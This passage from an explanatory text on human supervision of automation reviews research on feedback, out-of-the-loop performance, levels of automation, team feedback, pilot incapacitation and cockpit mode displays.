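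To test this, experimenters give one group a score after every practice attempt and another group a score after only some attempts, and later test both groups without scores. For simple laboratory movements, people who got fewer scores have often done better on the later test, as the hypothesis predicts. Results for more complex skills are less consistent, and frequent feedback has sometimes helped.

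Kieras and Bovair's experiment is weak evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. The computer corrected every wrong step during training, yet people still got more than 70 percent of the responses right a week later without feedback. But everyone received the same amount of correction, so they might have done even better with less.

Performance feedback can also change how hard people try without teaching them anything about the task. Levine and Schneider (1989), in *Feedback Effects in Computer-Based Skill Learning*, had college students practice searching for items in a category or finding faults in electronic circuits. Feedback that averaged the students' own past results in different ways had only weak effects on learning, but telling them how they compared with other people affected their performance. An improvement after such a comparison is poor evidence of a better mental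 model, because the comparison contains no information about circuits.

The guidance hypothesis isn't a reason to hide state feedback from supervisors. A trainee may later have to work without an instructor's score, but a plant operator will normally still have a thermometer, so practicing without one makes sense only as preparation for its failure. The hypothesis is more relevant to simulator training in which the computer points out each fault or mistake as it occurs. A trainee can do well in such sessions without learning to notice faults, and that problem would show up only in a session without the prompts.

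## Is missing feedback the cause, or is it passive watching?

People who have been watching automation often do badly when it fails and they have to take over. In the open-loop account, the cause is missing feedback. But a supervisor with every reading on the screen might still take over badly, because they had been watching the machine instead of making the decisions themselves, had stopped looking, or were out of practice. A better display would solve only some of these problems.

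### Four explanations

In their 1995 work on the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Kiris traced poor takeovers to lost skill and lost situation awareness. Awareness might suffer because of complacency and lapses in vigilance, a change in feedback, or a shift from active to passive processing of information. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) define the passive role as observing what another controller does and accepting or rejecting it. A person in this role doesn't plan or choose anything. Psychologists have found that people remember words they produce better than words they only read, so people plausibly also understand a situation better when they have to decide what to do about it.

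The explanations make different predictions about what happens if a designer restores all the missing information but the person goes on watching:

| Explanation | What the watcher lacks | Effect of restoring the information |
|---|---|---|
| Changed feedback | Information | Takeover improves |
| Passive processing | Understanding that comes from deciding | Little changes |
| Lapses of attention, excessive trust | A reason to look | Takeover improves only if the new cue attracts attention |
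| Lost skill | Practice | The person notices sooner but still controls the system poorly |

Accidents seldom show which explanation is right. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines plane taking off from Detroit, which killed all but one person on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for takeoff, the warning system that should have alerted them failed, and they didn't check the settings themselves. The crash involved both missing feedback and too much trust in a warning system, and either one might have been harmless without the other.

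Measuring only how well people take over has the same weakness. Suppose a takeover succeeds only if the person notices the failure, understands it and acts correctly. Someone who notices 50 percent of failures, understands 80 percent of those and acts correctly on 80 percent of the ones they understand will succeed 32 percent of the time. So will someone who notices 80 percent of failures but understands only 50 percent of those, if they act correctly just as often once they understand. An alarm that nobody could miss would raise the first person's success rate to 64 percent but the second person's to only 40 percent.

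### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend or make decisions, and varied how much control people kept over those decisions. When the expert system failed and people had to decide for themselves, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control lost less situation awareness.

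Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. This argument depends on ruling out two other causes, lost skill and changed feedback. Lost skill is easy to rule out because skills are unlikely to fade much during a laboratory session. Changed feedback is harder to rule out, since that requires at least that the people who decided and the people who watched see the same information.

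Even with identical screens, a person who makes a decision and a person who watches an expert system make it don't get the same feedback. Suppose the first person picks a route, expects it to be quick, and runs into a delay. The delay is response feedback on a decision whose reasons that person knows. Someone who watched the expert system pick the route sees the same delay, but may never have expected the route to be quick. Part of what Endsley and Kiris call passive processing may therefore be a loss of response feedback that no display can restore, because the expectation has to come from the watcher.

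### Ten ways to share a task

If passive watching reduces awareness, handing more of a task to a computer should reduce it further. Kaber and Endsley tested this with 30 university students, apparently in the same experiment that Endsley and Kaber (1999) published as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

Colored boxes of different sizes moved toward the center of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalized for those that got through. There were always more boxes than anyone could eliminate, so someone had to choose which to let go. Kaber and Endsley divided the work into four functions: monitoring the screen, generating possible strategies, selecting one, and carrying it out. They assigned each function to the student, the computer or both, which gave ten levels from manual control to full automation.

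Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random, and the student had to work manually for one minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

In normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices, and the fewest at two higher levels of automation, where it helped generate the strategies or generated them all. Students recovered better from failures when they had been helping to carry out the actions. They recovered worse, and dealt with fewer boxes afterward, at two levels where they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring the present, including the computer's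 failure.

The awareness results don't fit a simple theory of passive processing. Students working at different levels of automation did not differ significantly in what they perceived or predicted, but they did differ in how well they understood which boxes had priority and which were finished. They understood this better at the four levels where the computer selected the strategy or helped select it, including full automation, than under manual control. Kaber and Endsley attribute the improvement to a lighter workload, since students with less to decide had more time to look at the screen.

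One of those four levels, Automated Decision Making, was also one of the two with especially poor recovery. The students using it understood the task well but were slow to regain control, so awareness alone can't explain how well people recover. What they were doing just before the failure and where they were directing their attention also seem to matter.

This is still a weak test of what hours of monitoring do to people. In the failure trials, students spent three minutes of every ten in manual control, so they had regular practice and good reason to expect another failure. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, describes a related experiment with 30 people, in which he varied the share of time the automation was on from none to all. This had little effect on awareness or performance compared with how the person and computer divided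 the work. It had a larger effect on how hard people felt they were working. If watching were harmful in itself, awareness and performance should have worsened as people spent more time watching.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared a fully automatic process with one in which a computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they made that decision, which supports keeping people involved in decisions. But the decision gave them both something to do and a reason to follow what the computer was doing, so the result fits passive processing and lapses of attention equally well.

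### A display that nobody is watching

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people become complacent when automation works well. They found the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance when people have other tasks to do at the same time. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that passive watching itself makes people miss failures. These people only watched, but they had the information and no other tasks, and they noticed the failures. When people were busier, the other tasks competed with monitoring for their attention. However, noticing a failure is only the first step in taking over, and this laboratory result doesn't show that they would have known what to do next.

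"Complacency" is a loaded word for what happens when people are busy. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, as MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes it, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The difficulty is in deciding what counts as unjustified. If each check costs $c$ in time taken from other work, an unnoticed failure costs $F$, and there is a chance $p$ that a failure has happened since the last check, checking is worthwhile only when

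$$pF > c$$

If the automation fails in one interval out of a thousand, checking an interval is worthwhile only if the harm from missing a failure outweighs the effort of a thousand checks. Someone who looks less often as the automation proves more reliable may therefore be allocating attention sensibly. A low detection rate alone doesn't show excessive trust. An experimenter has to show that the person looks less often than this calculation justifies.

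According to Gouraud (2017), operators who feel that a system doesn't need them instinctively put less effort into monitoring it. This makes their minds more likely to wander, often without their noticing. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it.

People who don't look at a reading, like the crew of Flight 006 with the control wheel, need a cue that draws their attention to it. Parasuraman and Riley list how noticeable cues are, workload, and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor automation. In De Winter and Stanton's driving experiment, people using automation reacted quickly to stop signs, pedestrians and a braking car in front, but often didn't react when the automation failed while their own car was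 moving slowly. A slow car gives the driver little to notice, so it is unclear whether these drivers weren't looking or had almost nothing to see.

Driving researchers still don't agree on how much automation changes attention. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some experiments found many more glances away from the road when the automation was on, but others didn't. Some found unsuitable levels of mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

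### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Many small experiments have produced conflicting results, so researchers have tried pooling them. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the result of their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation does more of a job or takes on later stages of it, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing the information. They found that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

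The meta-analysis uses Kendall's tau, a number that shows how closely two rankings agree. In its simplest form, you take every pair of conditions in an experiment and check whether the one with more automation also had the higher score:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An experiment with four degrees of automation has six pairs. If five agree and one disagrees, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1 and perfect reversal gives −1. These are the averages over all the experiments that measured each outcome:

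| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit for routine work is well supported, but the harm after a failure is less certain. The averages for breakdowns and awareness are statistically significant only in one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 and 0.10. Tau also doesn't measure the size of each effect, and all but four of the experiments used students.

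The individual results also show how differently awareness and recovery can behave. One of the experiments, which Kaber, Onal and Endsley published in 2000, used a telerobot, a robot that a person controls from a distance. It can be compared with the navigation and moving-box experiments:

| Experiment | Awareness | Performance after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Endsley and Kiris) | −0.84 | −0.84 |
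| Telerobot (Kaber, Onal and Endsley) | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Moving boxes (Endsley and Kaber) | +0.60 | +0.03 |

In the first two, more automation came with lower awareness and worse recovery, as Endsley and Kiris's explanation predicts. With the moving boxes, awareness tended to improve with more automation, but recovery hardly changed. This complicates the "automation conundrum" in Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the idea that adding autonomy and reliability lowers awareness and makes a successful takeover less likely. Her earlier experiment suggests that when people are very busy, automation can improve their understanding by giving them time to look.

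The meta-analysis found the most harm when automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This seems to support the passive-processing explanation, because people who receive an analysis still have to make a decision. However, the results listed for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, were involved in both. The finding should get a larger test before designers treat the step from analysis to choice as a boundary.

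The pooled results offer even less evidence about feedback. The researchers checked whether the type of display affected the trade-off and found no relationship. They were reluctant to conclude that good displays don't help, because they had too few experiments to detect a benefit.

### A test with nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators doing realistic work in a full nuclear plant simulator. Wickens and colleagues describe the experiment in their reply. Operators used a computerized procedure system to test the plant's pressure relief system, working either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Eight crews completed each order of conditions. At some point a valve failed to close, much like the relief valve at Three Mile Island.

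Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse. They scored higher on situation awareness but rated themselves as more out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

The most important of the five objections from Wickens and colleagues is that the automated procedure system kept working when the valve failed, so it could have helped the crew deal with the fault. This is a fair objection to calling the experiment a test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. The result still matters because supervisors also have to find equipment faults while the automation is working, and the experiment offers no sign that more automation made these crews worse at that.

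They also object to the awareness measure, in which operators judged how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is vital without knowing whether the valve is open. The measure may therefore have captured lasting knowledge of the plant (part of the mental model) more than awareness of its present state. If so, the higher scores don't show that crews were getting better feedback.

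The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Eight crews may be too few to detect a moderate difference, and a non-significant result therefore doesn't show that there was no effect. The same problem affects the evidence for the lumberjack effect, much of which also comes from small experiments.

The remaining objection is less convincing. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning should have given more weight to the crews' feeling of being out of the loop. But people's ratings of their own awareness are a poor guide to their actual awareness, and here the crews' ratings didn't match their performance. The ratings may show that operators disliked their reduced role, or that they noticed a real loss the other measures missed, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

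The dispute is partly about what laboratory research is for. In an exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory data can be used to predict performance in a complex system, where behavior emerges unpredictably. They prefer to study complex settings directly and draw design principles from what they find. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's doubts about its usefulness in design. Wickens and colleagues later conceded that how far the effect applies to experts in real workplaces remains an open question.

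### Separating information from activity

An experiment could separate missing feedback from passive watching more cleanly by testing people in pairs. One person makes the decisions, and a partner watches a recording of the same screen. Half the pairs have a full display, and half have one with an important reading removed. Everyone then takes over after the same failure. If missing feedback is the main cause, the full display should help both watchers and deciders, and watchers who have it should do nearly as well as deciders. If passivity is the main cause, watchers should do worse than deciders even with the full display. Eye tracking would show whether people looked at the reading, and a test of manual control before and after would measure lost skill.

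Existing experiments cover parts of this design. In van den Eijkel and colleagues' flight simulator, pilots on autopilot noticed the engine failure, which showed on a gauge, as quickly as pilots flying by hand, but many missed the ice, which no gauge showed. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures efficiently when they had only one task. Together, these results suggest that passive supervisors can notice failures if the cue is there and they have attention to spare. Missing information and divided attention therefore explain more about whether people notice a failure than passivity does.

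The evidence about *understanding* is more mixed. The navigation experiment points to passive processing, but the moving-boxes experiment shows that people can understand more when they make fewer of the decisions. This may be because choosing a route requires a person to think about the situation, which should improve understanding, while choosing boxes against the clock may leave no time to think about anything else. None of the experiments described here directly varied how demanding the decisions were.

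*Acting* after the failure is the hardest part to explain, because a person who has been carrying out the actions has recent practice, feedback on their own commands and attention already on the task, and loses all three when that role is taken away. Giving part of the role back, as Endsley and Kaber recommend, may improve recovery even if the designer doesn't know which of the three mattered. The designer does need to know this if the only option is to add a display, and current evidence supports adding one mainly when supervisors fail to notice the problem.

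## What happens when feedback goes to a team?

Supervisors often work in crews, so the person who receives the feedback may not be the one who has to act on it. Most experiments on team feedback have given teams performance feedback as scores. Crews that run real equipment depend more on state feedback from one another, such as a warning that the plane is too low. Evidence about state feedback within crews comes mainly from accidents and flight simulators.

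### Whose error was it?

Suppose two people steer a cursor together. One controls its left-right position and the other its up-down position, and their team score is the sum of their errors. If the score is 20, the first player's error might be 5 and the second's 15, or the other way around. The attribution problem is that both players know the team should do better, but neither knows who should change what.

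A player can try a new technique and see whether the team score improves, but the partner's good and bad trials make the improvement harder to see. Suppose the technique lowers the player's error by $m = 3$ points on average, and each person's error varies by about $s = 3$ points from trial to trial anyway. By the formula for noticing a failure, again with $c = 3$, a player who sees an individual score needs nine trials to be confident that the technique works. In a team of $N$ people whose errors vary independently, the total varies by $\sqrt{N}$ times as much, so the number of trials is

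$$n = \left(\frac{c\,s\sqrt{N}}{m}\right)^2 = N\left(\frac{cs}{m}\right)^2$$

That makes 18 trials for a pair and 27 for a team of three, provided the others carry on as before. If they are also trying new techniques, a better score could be due to any of them.

An individual score avoids this problem but can discourage people from helping. If calling out directions adds 2 points to a player's own error and takes 5 off the partner's, the team's total error falls by 3 points, but the player sees only their own error rise.

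### Tracking a target together

Jentsch and colleagues built this conflict into a 1994 experiment, which Krahl, LoVerde and Scerbo describe in their chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua. Each partner controlled one direction of a cursor but saw the target only along the other partner's direction, so each had to rely on the other for guidance. The partner who controlled the horizontal direction received individual scores, team scores or no scores, while the other partner never received any.

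People with individual scores tracked significantly better than their partners, and the researchers concluded that those with scores had concentrated on their own tracking and neglected to give directions. People with team scores did not do significantly better than people with no score. The gap between partners doesn't prove that the team did worse, since the partner with the score may just have improved. But *Differential Effects Of Feedback As A Function Of Task Distribution In Teams*, a 1995 follow-up by Jentsch and colleagues, notes that such gains seem to come at the expense of tasks without feedback and sometimes lower the whole team's performance.

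One proposed remedy is to give people both individual and team scores. Krahl and Scerbo did so in a 1997 study. In the 1999 experiment, Krahl and colleagues tested the effect of removing the individual scores. Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a target that moved in a circle. Twelve worked in pairs, and the other 24 each shared the cursor with a computer, whose movements came from recordings of people who had tracked the target well or badly. The students completed 20 blocks of five trials and saw a team score after each block.

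Students with an expert computer partner started fairly well and stayed at that level, while those with a novice computer or a human partner started badly and improved. The pattern was much the same as in 1997, but errors were higher overall. Krahl and colleagues concluded that teams need both individual and team scores to do their best.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Krahl and colleagues compared the errors in two separate studies and reported no statistical test of the difference. Their control data, from people who tracked in both directions alone, came from the 1997 study. A new control group would have shown whether the 1999 students were worse at tracking. Neither study included people who saw only individual scores, so the team score may have added nothing.

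The students also got some individual feedback. A player could ask to control both directions for one trial, and the computer allowed this only if that player had tracked better than the partner on the previous trial. The screen showed who had control, so a player could find out who had tracked better by asking.

The more serious problem for the open-loop claim is that everyone in both studies could see the target and the cursor the whole time. They all had feedback about the system's states and responses, and only the scores differed. Kaber and colleagues' 2001 paper nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that such feedback helps.

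Even an individual score can partly reflect what the partner does. In another experiment in the same volume, Eischeid, Scerbo and Freeman had 24 students share a tracking task with a computer that tracked at either an expert or a novice level. Error in the direction that the student controlled averaged 8.6 with the expert computer and 14.7 with the novice. When the students controlled both directions, the two groups did not differ significantly. The novice computer's poor tracking evidently made its partners track worse too. An instructor who saw only the students' scores could have assigned extra practice to the wrong students.

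### Two loops in one person

*A multiple-goal, multilevel model of feedback effects* (DeShon, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2004) explains the conflict with two feedback loops. Each team member has an individual goal and a team goal, and compares the feedback with both. A shortfall on either goal prompts more effort toward it, but that effort often increases the shortfall on the other. Making one shortfall more noticeable should therefore draw effort away from the other goal.

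In a test of the model, 237 people in 79 teams of three worked on a simulated radar task and received individual feedback, team feedback or both. The results supported the model, including its prediction that feedback affects how people divide their effort. This test was larger and more direct than the tracking experiments, and it also suggests that people work on what the feedback measures.

People who get both individual and team feedback can see both shortfalls, but they still have to choose which to work on. *Enhancing Learning, Performance, and Adaptability for Complex Tasks* (Kozlowski and DeShon, 2005) reports a series of such experiments, including one in which 252 people generally turned to whichever goal was furthest from completion. That rule of thumb is reasonable but can mislead. If a minute's work would close either 1 point of a 30-point individual shortfall or 5 points of a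 10-point team shortfall, the minute is better spent on the team shortfall, even though it is smaller. People also prioritized goals that avoided a loss over goals that earned an equal gain.

A team can also show everyone each member's score separately, which avoids the attribution problem. Kozlowski and DeShon compared this with showing people only their own scores, in 180 teams of three. People who saw their teammates' scores learned more, but only in teams told to aim for good performance. Teams told to aim for mastery of the task learned about as much with either kind of feedback.

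Another experiment in the series had people plan when to switch to the team's work, without changing the scores. Some of the 263 participants made if-then plans linking a particular situation to a particular action. They noticed and dealt with more of the team's targets, and did so faster, than people who had only a general strategy. The benefit was mostly limited to people who formed the plans themselves. But the control group, who had neither a plan nor a strategy, dealt with more of their individual targets.

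*Mixing Individual Incentives and Group Incentives* (Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues) similarly argues that combining individual and group pay incentives can put team members in a social dilemma, in which what is best for each person is bad for the group. A score that affects someone's pay or promotion is both feedback and an incentive, so any plant that ranked its operators would have this problem.

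### Messages from an automated tutor

In *Analysis of Communication, Team Situational Awareness, and Feedback*, Ouverson, Ostrander and colleagues (2021) tested a computer tutor that monitors a team and gives it feedback while it works. Thirty-seven teams of three did a virtual surveillance task. Two spotters watched neighboring zones and told each other when a person was crossing the boundary between the zones. A third team member then judged how dangerous that person was. The teammates talked over an open audio channel and pressed a key to record each step.

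When the tutor detected repeated errors, it displayed a message such as "It is important to confirm at appropriate times". In half the conditions, only the person who had made the errors saw the message. In the other half, the whole team saw it, but it didn't name the person. The researchers expected the public messages to improve the team's shared awareness, but they found no significant difference on any of three quizzes.

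An anonymous message seen by three people has the same attribution problem as a team score, and it also interrupts two people who may have done nothing wrong. Messages appeared about every 27 seconds in the public condition and every 33 seconds in the private one. Of the 105 participants who commented, 37 found the feedback at least a little distracting, and only two teams reported no problems using it. The tutor also counted taking over a struggling teammate's task as an error and displayed messages discouraging it, though a human instructor might have praised it.

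The experiment can't show whether the tutor was better than nothing, because every team received feedback. The quizzes were also given only once, at the end, and covered the goals of each role and the order of the steps, so they measured people's mental models of the task more than their awareness of what was happening at any moment. Public feedback could have helped a spotter keep track of a particular crossing without affecting quiz scores.

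Ouverson and colleagues also describe an earlier, two-person version of the task that complicates the argument about attribution. Its tutor had little effect on performance overall. But people's ratings of their own performance significantly matched the tutor's assessment only when they received team feedback, not individual feedback or none. Team feedback also made people less likely to think their teammates had done badly. The messages concerned specific joint steps, such as acknowledging a handover, so they may have been easier to interpret than a single total.

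### How often performance feedback does harm

Research on performance feedback in general makes results like these less surprising. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 measured effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66 percent of people without it. But in more than a third of cases, feedback made performance worse.

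Chance variation between samples couldn't explain the harmful cases. Kluger and DeNisi point out in a later summary that, on average, it also didn't matter whether people heard that they had failed or succeeded. They proposed that feedback tends to work less well when it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. If they are right, a ranking of team members is riskier than a message that explains which step went wrong.

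These figures are for feedback on how well people perform, so they don't imply that readings from thermometers and warning lights make operators worse a third of the time. If designers turn those readings into a score for the operator, though, the score may also harm performance.

Whether feedback helps a team may also depend on how its members' work combines. Ertac, Gumren and Kockesen studied this with a mathematical model and an experiment. Giving feedback was better than withholding it when the best performer determined the team's result, unless everyone on the team was a low performer. Withholding it was usually better when the worst performer determined the result.

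A crew's work can include both situations. Noticing a fault takes only one alert person, so if three people each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing, at least one will do so 87.5 percent of the time. This helps the crew only if whoever notices the fault tells the others and they respond. A procedure in which each of the three must do one step correctly is a weakest-link task. Even if each person succeeds 90 percent of the time, the crew succeeds only 73 percent of the time.

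### The captain who didn't answer

On the night of June 17, 1979, a commuter plane carrying eight passengers and two pilots approached Hyannis, Massachusetts, in fog, with the captain flying. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the first officer said he made seven callouts during the descent, beginning with the first signal of the radio beam that guides planes to the runway and ending with "100 feet below" the minimum height. The captain acknowledged none of them. The plane hit trees a mile and a half from the runway, killing the captain and injuring everyone else.

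Norman uses this crash to argue that people can be out of the loop without any automation. The captain was also the president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. He rarely answered callouts, although the rules required him to, so his silence didn't seem unusual.

An answer to a callout is response feedback, because it shows that the other pilot has heard and can respond. What silence reveals depends on how often that pilot normally answers. Suppose a healthy captain answers 95 percent of callouts and an incapacitated one answers none. One unanswered call is then 20 times as likely if the captain is incapacitated, and two in a row are 400 times as likely, if a healthy captain's lapses are independent. If a healthy captain answers only 10 percent of callouts, seven unanswered calls in a row are just over twice as likely from an incapacitated captain:

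$$\frac{1}{0.9^7} \approx 2.1$$

The captain rarely answered callouts on ordinary days, so his silence was almost useless as a warning. At the last callout, the first officer looked outside because he believed the captain had the runway approach lights in sight. He had no reply from the captain to support this belief, so he was supervising him open-loop.

He did have other feedback. The NTSB thought the steep path, rapid descent and high speed should have worried him. He said the plane was below the correct path when he called "minimums", though he remembered nothing excessive about the descent. Norman suggests that social pressure kept him from acting against the man who had hired him.

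Norman also presents the captain's incapacitation as more certain than the investigators did. According to the NTSB's statement of probable cause, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, the board could not determine conclusively why the crew failed to react. The board believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired his performance, and it also blamed inadequate procedures for coordinating the crew. The two pilots had reported for duty 14 hours before the crash.

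### Noticing, speaking and taking over

United Airlines had already tested how crews respond when a captain becomes incapacitated without obvious signs, by having captains fake it during simulator approaches. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem, and 25 percent of the simulated flights hit the ground. Crews that crashed told the researchers that they wouldn't have let it happen in a real airplane. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) gives the average time to detect such an incapacitation as a minute and a half.

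DeJohn and colleagues also describe Chapman's analysis of a much larger set of simulator exercises, which had very different results. In these exercises, numbering more than 1,300, the pilot at the controls became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. In about 500 of them, an aircraft system also failed.

| | Exercises | Safety at risk | Would have crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a system failure | 500 | 15 | 8 |
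| Without one | 800 | 10 | 2 |

Less than 1 percent of Chapman's exercises would have ended in a crash, compared with a quarter of United's. But Chapman's crews knew that someone would become incapacitated during the drill, so they had good reason, unlike a crew on a routine flight, to treat even a brief silence as a warning. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* says that training can virtually eliminate the risk from an incapacitated pilot in an airline crew, and presents Chapman's study as the most comprehensive. His results show that crews can take over safely once they suspect the problem, but they are weaker evidence that crews will suspect it in time.

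Crews have a better record with incapacitated pilots in actual flights than in United's simulator. DeJohn and colleagues found 47 US airline flights between 1993 and 1998 on which a pilot became incapacitated or impaired, and only two ended in accidents, neither fatal. But many of these pilots lost consciousness or had other obvious symptoms, so their condition was much easier to notice than that of a pilot who sits upright and says nothing.

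A crew member who notices a problem must also act on it. In *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, Besco (1990) breaks the first officer's problem into steps, from detecting an anomaly to assuming command. A captain can take the controls at any time by saying "I've got it", but Besco found no accepted equivalent for a first officer. He thought first officers who expected reprisals would keep quiet. Under the flight manual at American Airlines, where he had been a captain, first officers were responsible for always offering a warning, however often the captain ignored it.

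Besco also recommends a detailed briefing before each critical phase of a flight. If the captain has said what speed and height to expect, the first officer can compare the approach with that plan without having to judge the captain's health. People need this kind of expectation to detect any failure. Such a briefing would have been useful at Hyannis even with a captain who never answered.

### Overhearing and feeling what the other person does

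Most feedback within a crew is less formal than a callout. Norman imagines a first officer who wonders aloud why the plane needs so much correction, and he draws on Edwin Hutchins's research on navigation teams. Hutchins found that continual talk keeps members of a close-knit crew attentive and informed, helps train newcomers, and exposes errors. An alarm works only if its designer anticipated the problem, but people can mention something odd before they understand it, as the second officer did when he told his captain about the fuel in tank 3.

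More talk isn't always better, however. In an experiment in which pairs of people defended a simulated base from enemy aircraft, the more successful teams communicated efficiently and often discussed their plans and the overall situation. Automation that spared them from constantly reading out information left more time for these discussions. But it may also remove some of the error checking that Hutchins valued. When one person reads out a number, a colleague can overhear it and realize that it is wrong. If the computer sends the number silently to the screen where it is needed, nobody else may check it.

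Pilots can also learn through the controls what a colleague is doing. In many planes, the two control wheels are linked, so when one pilot turns a wheel, the other wheel turns too. The second pilot learns of each command as the first pilot gives it, without either of them speaking. Sidesticks that don't move together don't provide this feedback.

The evidence on how much the link helps is indirect. Feeling a control move seemed to help people in Gilbert and colleagues' joystick experiment and on van den Eijkel and colleagues' icing flights, though neither result was conclusive. The crew in the fuel leak incident overlooked a turned wheel in plain view. A linked control therefore seems most likely to help a pilot who is already holding it. It also shows only what the other pilot is doing, so a first officer who feels the captain pull back on the column may still have to ask why.

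## Which kinds of feedback help supervisors, and which get in the way?

A first officer who feels the captain pull back on the column can ask why, but the supervisor of an automated system usually has only what its designers chose to display. That may be the system's current mode, how close it is to its limits, what it plans to do and why, or an alarm when a reading goes out of range. People use these kinds of feedback differently, and each kind tends to fail in a different way.

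### The current mode

A display of the automation's current mode helps a pilot only if the pilot notices that the mode has changed, remembers what the new mode does, and works out whether that fits the plan.

Supervisors can easily miss feedback even when it is displayed. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, Nadine Sarter describes how airliners of the 1990s showed modes as abbreviations, such as VNAV SPD or HDG SEL, on the main flight display. When a mode changed, a box briefly appeared around the abbreviation. The box was about the same color and brightness as the letters and had other symbols nearby, so a pilot who wasn't looking straight at it could easily miss it. Once the box disappeared, only a pilot who remembered the old mode could tell that it had changed.

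Sarter gives the example of an accident in which a crew apparently selected a mode controlling the plane's horizontal path to comply with an air traffic control instruction. That selection also made the software change the vertical mode, and the plane began to descend far too fast. The pilots didn't notice, and the plane hit a mountainside. Checking that the plane had turned as intended would have reassured them without revealing the descent.

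Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens later studied where pilots look. In their 2007 experiment, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew for an hour in a full simulator while a camera tracked their eyes. The pilots looked at basic flight readings much more than at the mode display. They often failed to check that the system had accepted a mode they had selected, and they often missed changes the system made on its own. Sometimes they looked at the new mode but didn't work out what it meant for the plane. The researchers blamed both the displays and gaps in the pilots' understanding.

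Eye tracking is limited evidence of awareness because, as Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, people can look at an indication without being aware of it, and can be aware of things they haven't looked at. A pilot who sees the altitude rising steadily can reasonably infer, without checking the mode display, that the plane is in a climbing mode. This inference saves effort, but it fails when two modes make the plane fly the same way for a while. For example, a plane that will hold its altitude indefinitely looks just like one that will start descending in five minutes, and only the mode display distinguishes them.

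### Feeling a change

Pilots cannot keep watching a small box, so researchers have tried to alert them through the skin, which Sarter says "is rarely ever busy". Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Aaron Sklar and Sarter with 21 flight instructors in a simulator. A third of them learned of changes in the automation from the usual visual display, a third from a vibration on the wrist, and the rest from both.

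The instructors with only the visual display noticed 83 percent of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The instructors who felt a vibration responded in about two seconds instead of five in one case, and about a second faster for most other events. Vibration alone worked about as well as both cues together, so the visual cue seems to have added little to detection. A pilot still needs the visual cue to identify the new mode, unless the vibration's position or timing also indicates it.

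Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm wearing the device was busy, for instance moving the controls, and a real cockpit also shakes. Each group had only seven people, and the device was new to them. Pilots might learn to ignore the vibrations after feeling one at every routine mode change for a thousand hours. In another simulator study, Mark Nikolic and Sarter tested visual cues at the edge of the pilot's field of view. These may be less effective than vibrations but did far better than the standard mode display.

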